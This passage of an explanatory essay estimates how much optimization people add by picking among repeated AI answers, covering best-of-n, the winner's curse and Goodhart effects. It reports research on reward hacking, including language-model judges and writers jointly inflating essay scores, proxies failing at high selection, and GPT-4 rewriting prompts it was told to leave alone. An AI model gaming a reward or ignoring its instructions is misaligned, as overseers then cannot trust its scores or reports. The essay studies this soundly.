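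The half-logarithm limit is only an analogy for the human loop. It measures drift in a population, whereas the owner keeps a single plan and can save a copy so that it isn't lost to bad luck. A round also doesn't correspond to one noisy signal. An owner who reads four plans makes four noisy judgments, although choosing one plan passes on at most two bits. Even for biology, the essay describes the formula as an approximation that fails when a variant is very rare or nearly universal.

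A model's revisions also respond to complaints, whereas mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs. An owner who objects to the cost of packaging, for example, gets new ideas about packaging. As a result, plans can improve faster than through selection alone, and they can also change for reasons unrelated to the owner's choices.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes this point with an imagined tradition in which songs become simpler with each generation of singers. Such a steady trend is safe evidence of selection only in genetics, where nothing else plausibly produces one. Singers might simplify songs as they learn them, even if nobody selects the simpler ones. If the owner's plans become bolder every round, the model may likewise be pushing them in that direction. The owner could check by repeating the conversation and accepting a random answer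 each time.

Human choices can accumulate even when the variation is random. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes the DarwinTunes experiment, in which a program randomly mutated and combined short melodic loops, and listeners' preferences determined which ones reproduced. Over generations, the harmonies and rhythms came closer to those of Western pop music.

### One illustration, counted in bits

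In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the essayist Gwern estimated how much selection went into a single picture. The picture, a staring eye in a jar, was generated with Midjourney and illustrates an error page on Gwern's website. Gwern counted the bits each human decision contributed and treated every figure as an upper limit.

| Decision | Bits, at most |
|---|---|
| More than 9,000 earlier ratings that taught Midjourney Gwern's taste | 13 |
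| A style reference, chosen from perhaps 1,000 | 9 |
| A prompt of about eight words | 20 |
| 5 to 10 rounds of picking the best of four images | 20 |
| Erasing and regenerating about a ninth of the picture | 2.1 |
| Choosing between two ways of enlarging it | 1 |
| Total | 65 |

The picking accounts for less than a third of the total, and eight words of prompt contribute as much as all ten rounds. Some of the picking also went into rejecting malformed pictures, such as those with badly mangled hands, rather than serving Gwern's idea. Fruit of Preterition describes something similar in evolution, where selection uses most of its capacity to remove harmful mutations, leaving only the rest for new adaptations.

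The entry for the ratings is the weakest. Gwern took the base-two logarithm of 9,000, about 13 bits, which is the information in picking one item out of 9,000. But Gwern made 9,000 separate judgments. If each was a choice between two images, it could provide up to one bit, so the upper limit is 9,000 bits. The useful amount is surely much smaller, since many ratings repeat the same preferences and most have nothing to do with an eye in a jar.

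It would be better to measure how much the ratings improve Midjourney's chances of producing an acceptable picture. If one picture in 100 were acceptable with the ratings and one in 10,000 without them, the ratings would have contributed 6.6 bits to this picture. Without such a test, 13 is a guess that could be too high or too low, and the 65-bit total is not a true upper limit.

Gwern also suggested that a perfect image model could reach the same picture from best-of-4 choices alone in fewer than 30 rounds, but at two bits per round, 65 bits would take 33 rounds, or 132 images. Gwern's actual process was far less efficient. By the essay's estimate, the picture contains about six times as much information as a typical blog illustration and took perhaps 100 times the effort.

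### Choosing among branches

Midjourney's four-image grid makes picking easy, but most chat programs show one answer at a time. Loom is an interface that arranges a text model's possible continuations in a tree. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes language models as generators of many possible worlds, an idea Loom draws on. In the published code (socketteer, *loom*), a user writes an opening and asks GPT-3 for several continuations, which appear as branches. The user picks one, asks for continuations of that, and can bookmark any point or go back and try another branch.

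*the compleat cybornaut* recommends 5 to 10 continuations near the start, when variety is most useful, and fewer than three later on. Someone who chose among eight continuations for three rounds and then between two for the next 17 would read 58 passages and could add at most 26 bits of optimization. The guide calls this pruning "manual iterative rejection sampling". The user doesn't have to type anything more, but every branch they keep becomes part of what the model reads next. Going back to an earlier branch does not weaken the kᵀ bound as long as no point in the tree gets more than k continuations. Editing a passage by hand does weaken it, because the user adds words that the model did not offer.

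Advocates of this way of working want the person to stay in charge of planning and goals while the model supplies ideas. Programmers are still building tools for it. *First Cloth* (2026) records the first use of one called coloom. A person wrote an opening, an older base model continued it in two directions, and Anthropic's Claude wrote the ending.

### When the oracle only predicts

A person can also write the plans and ask an oracle only what each would achieve. How hard this makes the search depends on which questions the oracle can answer.

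Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices and only one of the million or so combinations works. The user asks whether any plan that begins with "yes" would succeed. If not, the first choice must be "no". They then keep that first choice and ask the same question about the second, and after 20 questions they have the whole plan. In general, a user can find a plan with n yes-or-no choices by asking n questions. No method can reliably do it with fewer yes-or-no answers, since even the best question only halves the number of remaining plans.

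With questions like these, however, the oracle does the search, and the user only copies out the result one choice at a time. To answer the first question, the oracle must determine whether any of 524,288 complete plans works, either by checking them one at a time or by using a shortcut.

Choosing part by part requires similar knowledge. Beirami and colleagues cite an argument from *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that a score for unfinished text is meaningful only if it reflects how the finished text is likely to score. A shop owner who prefers one half-written plan to another is predicting for themselves which will be better when finished.

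Now suppose the oracle can predict only whether a complete plan works. Each "no" rules out a single plan, so the user needs about 524,000 questions on average, and each further choice in the plan doubles that number. The search is this hard only when the oracle gives nearly right plans the same answer as hopeless ones. If it instead predicts a rating that rises a little with each correct choice, the user can change one choice at a time and find the plan in at most 21 questions, much as the weasel program finds its letters.

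An oracle that gives only probabilities can still reveal the plan. The user could ask how likely a plan that begins with "yes" is to succeed if coin flips decide the other 19 choices. The exact answer is either zero or one in 524,288, so the user learns the first choice just as they would from a direct question. If the oracle rounds to the nearest percent, both answers become 0%, and the user may have to try all 8,192 combinations of the first 13 choices before getting an answer of 1%.

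## How much do people gain in practice by asking again?

The upper limits calculated so far assume a person who judges every answer correctly and never tires. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured how well ordinary people do when they ask ten times.

### Ten tries at the same picture

In December 2023 the researchers showed each participant one of 15 pictures and asked them to reproduce it by prompting an image model. Participants had 25 minutes, had to make at least ten attempts, and saw each result beside the target. They earned $4, plus $8 if their closest image ranked in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

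The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. None of the models had access to earlier attempts, so people could improve their results only by changing their wording.

A good image can come from a good prompt or from luck. To separate the two, the researchers generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target, where a perfect match scores 1. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that turns images with similar content into similar lists of numbers.

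DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher on average than DALL-E 2 users, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the scores rose by 0.0084, or 51% of the difference. Nearly all the rest came from the DALL-E 3 users' prompts, which were 24% longer on average and gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2.

The near-even split is imprecise, because the reported p-value implies that better prompts could have contributed between about 0.001 and 0.015. The split also describes only the gain from changing models. The gain from asking again is the trend over people's ten attempts, an increase of 0.0011 per attempt with DALL-E 2 and 0.0021 with DALL-E 3.

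| Change | Gain in similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| Running the same prompts on DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2 | 0.008 |
| Using prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.008 |
| Going from the first to the tenth attempt with DALL-E 2 | 0.010 |
| Going from the first to the tenth attempt with DALL-E 3 | 0.019 |

By this measure, people gained slightly more from nine more attempts with DALL-E 3 than from the upgrade from DALL-E 2. At 0.23 standard deviations, the gain from the extra attempts is still small compared with the differences among prompts. It is enough to move a typical prompt from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

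Scores fell on the second attempt because many people wrote as if the model remembered the first, but scores recovered on the third.

Jahani and colleagues also compared each person's first attempt with their best and found a clear improvement with every model. This is weaker evidence of learning, since the best of ten attempts would usually beat the first even if the prompts varied at random. But it does reflect the improvement users end up with, because people normally keep only their best result.

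The more successful participants tended to revise their previous prompt instead of starting over, but after a poor result, a moderate change worked better than a small one. When a prompt happened to produce a better image than it usually would, the participant changed it less on the next attempt. These attempts scored better than those that followed unlucky images, but a lucky first image made no lasting difference.

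GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of the benefit of DALL-E 3, often because it added details or changed the meaning. The true loss was probably larger, because GPT-4 also changed 59% of the prompts in the comparison group, where the researchers had told it not to, though it changed them less.

The participants could compare every attempt with the target, as Dawkins's weasel program does. The shop owner can't do that, so may gain less from ten tries.

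### How often people ask again

Outside the laboratory, the number of rounds depends heavily on the product. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reported in the June edition of its Economic Index that the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds. In Claude Code, an agent used mostly by software developers, the median session that produced a post or article had one human prompt, though the requests were similar. An agent can draft and revise by itself, so a single prompt may mean that the agent did the searching instead of the person.

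People also take more turns on more valuable work. Conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third.

The closest available figure for how often people take the first answer is the share of "directive" conversations, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth. In the January edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) put this share at 27% in January 2025, 39% in August and 32% in November. Some of these users may have retried in a new chat or rewritten the answer themselves, so the figures don't measure how many were satisfied.

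The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a much higher figure for refinement. In 85.7% of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, people built on earlier answers instead of accepting the first one. But the sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out everyone who asked once and stopped.

In the same data, asking for changes and checking the answer seem to be separate habits. When a conversation produced something like a document or a program, people were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine the answer than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. They may have done some of that checking outside the chat, for instance by running the program.

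In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) used conversations from February 2026 to compare people who had joined at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users were more likely to work through a task in several rounds, and their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the task and other differences. However, Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and people who found Claude unhelpful may have stopped using it within six months.

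By contrast, frequent users of generative AI did somewhat worse in Jahani and colleagues' picture task, and they changed their prompts more between attempts. Experience may therefore help mainly with the kinds of task a person already uses the model for. The usage figures cover only Claude, and people may behave differently with other chatbots.

### An estimate in bits

Usage logs record how many rounds a person took, but not how rare the final result would have been as a first answer, so any estimate of the optimization in a typical session is rough.

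In the picture experiment, picking the best of ten equally good prompts would add about 3.3 bits. Improved wording over the session probably adds another 0.5 to 1 bit, depending on how much one person's attempts vary. The total is about 4 bits in 22 minutes, the median time for the whole task.

The gain for the 13-round blog post is harder to estimate because the writer can ask for specific changes. Suppose six of the 12 follow-ups each add a feature found in one in four first drafts, such as a shorter opening or a particular example. If the features are independent and last through later rounds, the session adds 12 bits. If only three changes last and each is found in half of first drafts, it adds 3 bits. If all 12 follow-ups each add a lasting one-in-four feature, it adds 24 bits.

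| Session | Estimated bits added by the user |
|---|---|
| Accepting the first answer | 0 |
| Ten attempts at a picture | About 4 |
| A blog post in 13 rounds | About 12, plausibly 3 to 24 |

Even the top of this range is far below the 65 bits that Gwern counted for one carefully made picture. Many of the bits a writer adds by choosing also reflect personal taste, so readers may not find the result much better than the first draft.

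About one first answer in 4,000 would match a 12-bit result. An ordinary session could therefore reach the shop's one-in-1,000 gaming plan, but only if the owner's follow-ups happened to lead toward it. Follow-ups that select only for tone and formatting bring the owner no closer to fraud, even if they add up to 12 bits.

### Interactive evolution and fatigue

People were searching by hand with computers long before chatbots. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds the next generation from the best. In interactive evolution, a person's judgment replaces the formula. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) surveys its use in graphics, music, industrial design, speech processing and the fitting of hearing aids. Quality in these tasks is easier to see or hear than to define in a formula.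 For example, only the wearer can tell how a hearing aid sounds.

User fatigue usually limits these systems to 10 to 20 candidates per generation and 10 to 20 generations. If the user picks one parent each time, 10 generations of 10 candidates allow at most 33 bits from 100 judgments, and 20 generations of 20 allow at most 86 bits from 400 judgments.

Tired people also judge less accurately. When a person chooses between two options, a drop in accuracy from 75% to 60% cuts their contribution per choice from 0.19 bits to 0.03, so the last hour of a long session may add very little.

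A chat user usually sees fewer candidates per round than this, but can ask for a particular change instead of waiting for a random mutation to produce it. This is probably why chat users can get useful results in a dozen rounds with only one answer per round.

Picbreeder was a website where users evolved pictures. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a large online experiment in combining many users' choices. Each picture came from a small network of mathematical functions that set the color of every point from its position. Users chose the pictures they liked, and the program produced variations on them, sometimes adding a function to the network. An earlier paper, also called *Picbreeder*, credits the site's exceptional output to this growing complexity and to branching, which let users continue evolving pictures that others had published.

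Nearly all random networks produce similar, uninteresting patterns, so a person who starts from scratch may tire before anything recognizable appears. Branching lets them skip those early generations. If five people take turns, each choosing one of 20 pictures in each of 20 generations, the last picture results from 100 generations of selection, which can add at most 432 bits.

Picbreeder also depended on volunteers who enjoyed the task. Fewer people would spend an evening improving a stranger's plan for a shop's customer service.

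Language models have worsened the fatigue problem by producing text faster than people can read it. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents write. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response. These tools save reading time, but people who use them may be choosing among summaries instead of the answers themselves.

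### Why ten answers may amount to two

Reading ten answers helps less if they are nearly the same. Suppose nine of the shop owner's ten plans recommend answering complaints within a day, in slightly different words. The owner can pick the best wording but has hardly any choice of strategy.

The loss is easy to calculate if the quality of each plan has two parts. All ten plans share one part because they rest on the same idea, while the other part is specific to each plan. Let ρ be the share of the variation in quality that comes from the common part, measured against plans based on many different ideas. Picking can act only on the remaining variation, so the expected gain becomes

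√(1−ρ) × E,

where E is the gain from the same number of unrelated plans. The effective number of options is the number of unrelated plans that would give the same gain.

| Share of variation in common (ρ) | Gain from the best of 10, in standard deviations | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 4 to 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | Fewer than 2 |

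Asking for more near-copies helps little. When ρ is 0.8, choosing from 100 plans gains about as much as choosing from four or five unrelated ones. Matching the gain from ten unrelated plans would take about 2,000 near-copies.

The earlier formulas for best-of-n still hold. The best of ten near-copies still averages the 91st percentile of what the model would write, but that is only slightly better than the 50th. If ρ is 0.8 compared with the shop's original mix of honest plans, the best of ten raises the rating by 0.27 stars instead of 0.35.

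### How similar are repeated answers?

Researchers usually measure similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A similarity near 1 means that two texts are almost alike by this measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested language models on 100 questions that each have many possible good answers. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between two of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Making the models' choice of words more random did not solve the problem, and different models often gave very similar answers too.

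*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the measurement in September with 15 models and 50 answers to each version of a question. Its results agree with the original figure, despite using different questions and models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), from the same month, also reports that every model's repeated answers stayed close together over 100 prompts.

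However, some models vary their answers more than others. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compared repeated answers to marketing tasks, which resemble the shop owner's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most varied ideas, while Grok 3 Beta and two Llama models tended to repeat themselves. Models trained to reason at length were not consistently more or less varied than the others.

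*DevBench* (2026), a test of code-writing models, found an average similarity of only 0.094 among coding exercises generated from the same prompt. This doesn't establish that asking again produces different approaches, because the measure compares the words and symbols in two texts, not their meaning. Two programs that use the same method with different variable names can get a low similarity score, and the exercises may also have been about different problems.

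An embedding similarity of 0.8 does not mean that ρ is 0.8. Two plans for the same shop will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity even when one works and the other fails. Changing one sentence can also turn an honest plan into a fraudulent one. Measuring ρ would require scoring the quality of many answers, including answers based on different ideas. The embedding studies make it likely that ten answers to an open-ended question amount to fewer than ten options, but they can't show whether the number is two or seven.

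Near-copies also worsen the trade-off between quality and risk. If one in 1,000 of the model's answers is still a plan to game the rating, the owner who picks among ten gains less from the honest plans but runs the same 1% risk of choosing fraud.

Changing the request can help. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested several rewordings, including one that told the model to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. These rewordings made the answers more varied by the embedding measure and the most common idea less dominant. However, they also changed the typical answer length to between 0.74 and 3 times the original, which may explain part of the effect. The paper does not conclude that the models produced more distinct ideas. An owner who asks for something unusual may get more real options, but the new wording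 also changes the base distribution, so the one-in-1,000 figure for gaming plans may no longer hold.

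## When does choosing harder make the chosen answer worse?

The gains calculated for best-of-n are for an owner who judges every plan correctly. Real owners go by how promising a plan looks, and some plans look better than they are. An owner who reads more plans is more likely to find an excellent one, but also more likely to find one they badly overrate. Whether the extra reading helps or hurts depends on which kind the owner rates highest.

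### The winner's curse

Suppose a plan's proxy score U is its true value V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

Let V and X be independent and normally distributed, and measure both from their averages. A high score then reflects some quality and some luck, and the best estimate of a plan's true value is a fixed fraction of its score:

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²),

where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of true value and error. If the owner's errors vary as much as the plans do, the fraction is one half.

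The highest score among 100 plans is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of scores is √2 times that of quality because scores include the errors. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the winning plan's score is therefore 3.55 above average, but its quality is only 1.77 above average.

This gap is the winner's curse. Khalaf and colleagues trace the term to auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated what the item was worth. The gap appears even when the owner's errors average zero over all the plans, because the plans that win tend to be ones the owner overestimated.

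| Plans read | How good the winner looks | How good it is | Winner under perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Choosing from more plans still helps here, although the gap between the apparent and actual gain also grows. With the shop's honest plans, the best of 100 appears to raise the rating by 0.55 stars but actually raises it by 0.38. A perfect judge would get the same actual gain from 16 plans. In general, the actual gain is the gain under perfect judgment multiplied by the correlation between score and true value, which is 0.71 in this example.

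An owner who knows about the curse can halve their expectations, but this doesn't change which plan ranks first. To choose a better plan, they need to judge the plans more accurately. With time for 200 judgments, they could read 200 plans once, for an average gain of 1.94 standard deviations, or read 100 plans twice and average the two impressions, for a gain of 2.05. Rereading helps only if the owner makes different errors the second time, so an owner who falls for the same phrase both times gains nothing from it.

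Errors also build up when each round starts from the last winner. Suppose the owner picks the best of four revisions five times, and each round's revisions differ as much as first drafts do. If the gains add up, the final plan looks 7.3 standard deviations better than average but is only 3.6 better. If the owner instead picks once among 20 separate plans, the chosen plan looks 2.6 standard deviations better than average and is 1.3 better. The five rounds produce a better plan, but the owner overrates it by more.

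### Errors with a heavy tail

True value keeps rising in the table because enormous errors are as rare as enormous differences in quality. Suppose instead that the owner overrates one plan in 1,000 by ten standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, only about one plan in 10²³ is really that much better than average. A plan that looks ten standard deviations better than average therefore almost certainly scored that high because of an error, and its real quality is probably ordinary.

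Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider a chooser who accepts only answers that score above some bar. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors are heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, are independent of quality, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the bar rises, the expected true value of an accepted answer eventually returns to the average of all answers. If the errors instead have a thinner tail than any exponential, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as the bar rises.

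Heavy-tailed errors of this kind waste the owner's effort, but they don't make the final choice worse than average. After a long enough search, the chosen answer is about as good as the first one would be on average.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, find a similar rise and fall in a simulated industry of 50 firms. Each firm is equally likely to have high or low skill, and its performance is its skill plus a luck term that it draws once and keeps. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing tenth. The share of skilled firms rises when luck is normally distributed, but when luck has a very long tail, the share rises at first and then falls back toward 50%. In that case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20.

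The decline disappears if firms draw new luck every period, because each period tests their skill again. It also disappears if firms survive by passing a fixed bar instead of by outperforming others. Similarly, a shop owner's favorite plan keeps the luck of its first reading until someone else reads it or the owner tries it out. The owner can avoid the extreme scores, where luck matters most, by accepting the first plan that meets a fixed standard.

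Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs trained to score text as people would. Most of their samples looked light-tailed, and none clearly showed a heavy tail. People's misjudgments may be distributed differently, especially when a rare kind of plan can completely fool the person judging it.

### When some plans are harder to judge

True value can also fall without heavy tails if the owner judges some plans less accurately than others. Suppose 90% of the model's plans are familiar to the owner and 10% are unfamiliar, and both types are equally good on average. The owner's error is 0.5 standard deviations of quality on familiar plans and 3 on unfamiliar ones.

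Under the winner's curse formula, a plan's average value is 80% of its score if it is familiar but only 10% if it is unfamiliar. The owner picks an unfamiliar plan that scores 5 over a familiar one that scores 3, even though the unfamiliar plan is worth 0.5 on average and the familiar one 2.4.

| Plans read | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
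| 300 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 |

An owner who reads 20 plans will usually pick a familiar one. With 100 plans, the top score usually belongs to an unfamiliar plan, because unfamiliar plans' scores are more spread out. By 300 plans, nearly all winners are unfamiliar, and their true value starts to rise again very slowly. An owner who discounted each type of plan's scores by the right fraction before comparing them would gain from every extra plan.

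*A normative theory of luck* describes a similar model of success that Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In some settings early success strongly reinforces itself, so early luck can overwhelm merit. The most successful people are likely to come from those settings, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but affect only plans within one standard deviation of average quality. As the bar for acceptance rises, overrated middling plans eventually outnumber excellent ones among those accepted. The paper says the expected true value of an accepted plan approaches the average, but the limit works out to one standard deviation above it. With either limit, searching longer eventually stops improving the expected true value.

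### The hacking threshold

For choosing harder to produce a plan that is worse than average, the highest scores have to belong to bad plans, as they do with the shop's gaming plan. Suppose getting caught with fake reviews would leave the owner 10 standard deviations worse off than an average honest plan. As before, one plan in 1,000 games the rating and outscores all the others. If the owner judges the honest plans perfectly, the expected true value of the winner is

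(1−p)ⁿ × E − 10 × [1 − (1−p)ⁿ],

where p is 1/1,000 and E is the expected best of n honest plans. This comes to 1.4 for 10 plans, peaks at 1.7 for about 35 and falls to 1.3 for 100. An owner who reads more than about 250 plans would do better to accept the first one.

Khalaf and colleagues call such a peak the hacking threshold. Beyond it, stronger selection lowers expected true value even though the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. Their analysis covers any relationship between score and true value. Let v(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u in the proxy ranking. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of those answers by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true value of the winner is

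f(n) = n ∫ v(u) uⁿ⁻¹ du,

with u running from 0 to 1. The paper's main theorem states that if true value is bounded, f either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns.

| Pattern | True value as n grows | How it could arise in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | The owner misjudges plans slightly, but better plans score higher on average |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls | Scores track quality except at the very top, where the gaming plans are |
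| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises | Slick, empty plans outscore plain good ones, but the best plans score higher still |
| Immediate decline | Falls | The owner likes exactly the features that make plans fail |

Steady improvement is one of the theorem's four patterns, so decline is not inevitable, despite the theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". More draws eventually help if true value is still rising with score among the highest-scoring plans, and eventually hurt if it is falling there.

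The claim of a single turning point is also too strong. Suppose a plan has a true value of 1 if its proxy score is between the 10th and 20th percentiles or between the 98th and 99th, and 0 otherwise. The winner's expected true value falls from 0.11 with one draw to 0.04 with three, rises to 0.25 with 69, and then falls again, so it turns twice. The proof uses a result about how often a fixed function changes sign, but the function in the proof changes with n. For best-of-n, the claim does hold if true value turns at most once as the proxy score rises.

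The owner who reads both familiar and unfamiliar plans also faces two turning points, so when deciding whether to stop, they can't take a drop in quality as proof that every longer search would be worse. But they would need about 50,000 plans to get back to the quality they had at 20.

### Hedging and pessimism

Researchers saw true value rise and then fall before they had a theory to explain it. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one scoring program as the truth and trained other programs on its preferences. As they selected answers more strictly by the trained programs' scores, the first program's score for the chosen answers improved and then declined. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that experiment depended on the answers' quality, because independent errors with light tails would not have caused a decline.

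One remedy is hedging, or limiting how hard one selects on a flawed score. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both proxy scores and known true values to calculate the n at which f stops rising. It can also tune the softened version of best-of-n, which chooses partly at random.

A controlled test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy that was misleading for only the top-scoring 5%. From about 50 draws onward, softened selection with the best setting yielded about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. Further tests used proxies trained on simulated preferences, including some with 25% label noise. Hedging found the peak in true reward when there was one, but when a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it. Aminian and colleagues likewise find that softened selection helps most when the proxy is poor.

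Hedging requires some knowledge of true value, which the chooser lacks. HedgeTune needs that knowledge only once, for calibration, but the shop owner would still have to carry out many plans to learn how many to read before choosing one.

Pessimism instead lowers the scores of answers that the chooser has little experience judging. *From Curiosity to Caution* implements this with a second neural network that learns to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method subtracts a penalty proportional to the prediction error. The researchers tested this on a small Llama model's answers to three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at 512 draws.

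| Problems | Reward score alone | Reward score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3, falling to 71.5 | 82.6, falling to 81.1 | 81.3, falling to 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5, falling to 8.5 | 12.3, falling to 10.1 | 13.6, falling to 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3, falling to 1.7 | 18.5, falling to 11.0 | 22.9, falling to 22.1 |

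On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. On the other two sets, the best method ignored the reward score and chose the most typical answer, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K. Choosing typical answers may work well when a problem has one correct solution that several lines of reasoning can reach. A shop owner who always chose the most typical plan would avoid most fraud but miss any unusually good idea.

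### Research ideas before and after testing

All of those experiments used programs as judges. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested how well human experts judge ideas that nobody has tried. They took research ideas about prompting language models that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Experts had written some of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the experiments and wrote short papers about the results. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

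| Average score out of 10 | 24 AI ideas, before | 24 AI ideas, after | 19 human ideas, before | 19 human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher at first and lower afterward, though with so few ideas the final differences are not statistically significant. The larger drop for AI ideas is significant on all four measures.

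Reviewers of untested ideas often assumed that the experiments would succeed, but that can't fully explain why the AI ideas' scores fell, because the human ideas mostly kept theirs. The researchers may also have weakened the AI ideas while carrying them out. In six cases they ran an automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human participants, which removed part of what had impressed reviewers in at least one case. But leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

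The winner's curse may account for part of the drop. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Experts therefore saw only AI ideas that had ranked highly on a proxy score. If the same superficial features raised both the program's rankings and the reviewers' scores, the selected ideas would have impressed reviewers at first and disappointed them later. Si and colleagues did not test unselected AI ideas, so they can't say how much of the drop came from selection.

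Early overall scores barely predicted later ones, which is more direct evidence about picking by hand. The correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the ideas that most excited reviewers at first tended to turn out slightly worse.

The sample of 24 AI ideas is too small to rule out a true correlation of about 0.3 for the overall score. Even at that correlation, picking the best of 100 would gain only 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, since the final reviews contain errors and some researchers carry out ideas better than others. Shop plans may also be easier to judge than research ideas. Still, an owner who can't tell which plans will work gains little from reading more of them.

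### Essays revised to please a judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when each revision responds to a flawed judge. The researchers started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a language model rated an essay and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote it, and they repeated this cycle five times. Human annotators with humanities backgrounds then scored every version using the same criteria. No annotator saw two versions from the same series.

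GPT-3.5's ratings rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the model and the human raters. GPT-4's ratings were also too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the study shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how common it is in 2026.

The inflated ratings depended on what the judge had seen. A copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each essay without the earlier conversation gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also not statistically significant when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the writer exploited the same misunderstandings of the criteria, and that a shared history made this worse.

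A person revising a plan with a chatbot has also seen the earlier versions. The study did not test human judges who had followed the revisions, so it can't show that they would lose perspective in the same way. But it does suggest an easy precaution for a long session, which is to show the first and last versions to someone who has seen neither.

### Why training on approval is different

A person can also use their judgments to train the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's ratings, and training then adjusts the language model to score higher with the reward model. Errors in judgment can do more damage here than when a person only chooses among answers. The owner's choice among 20 plans doesn't change how likely the model is to write a persuasive bad one, but training can make such plans more common, which raises the risk in every later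 choice.

Developers usually limit over-optimization by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Some rare answers then have such large rewards that making them slightly more common greatly raises the average. A model can therefore earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while its answers are no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the answers' true value keeps rising as the penalty is relaxed.

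## Does the loop turn up plans that exploit loopholes?

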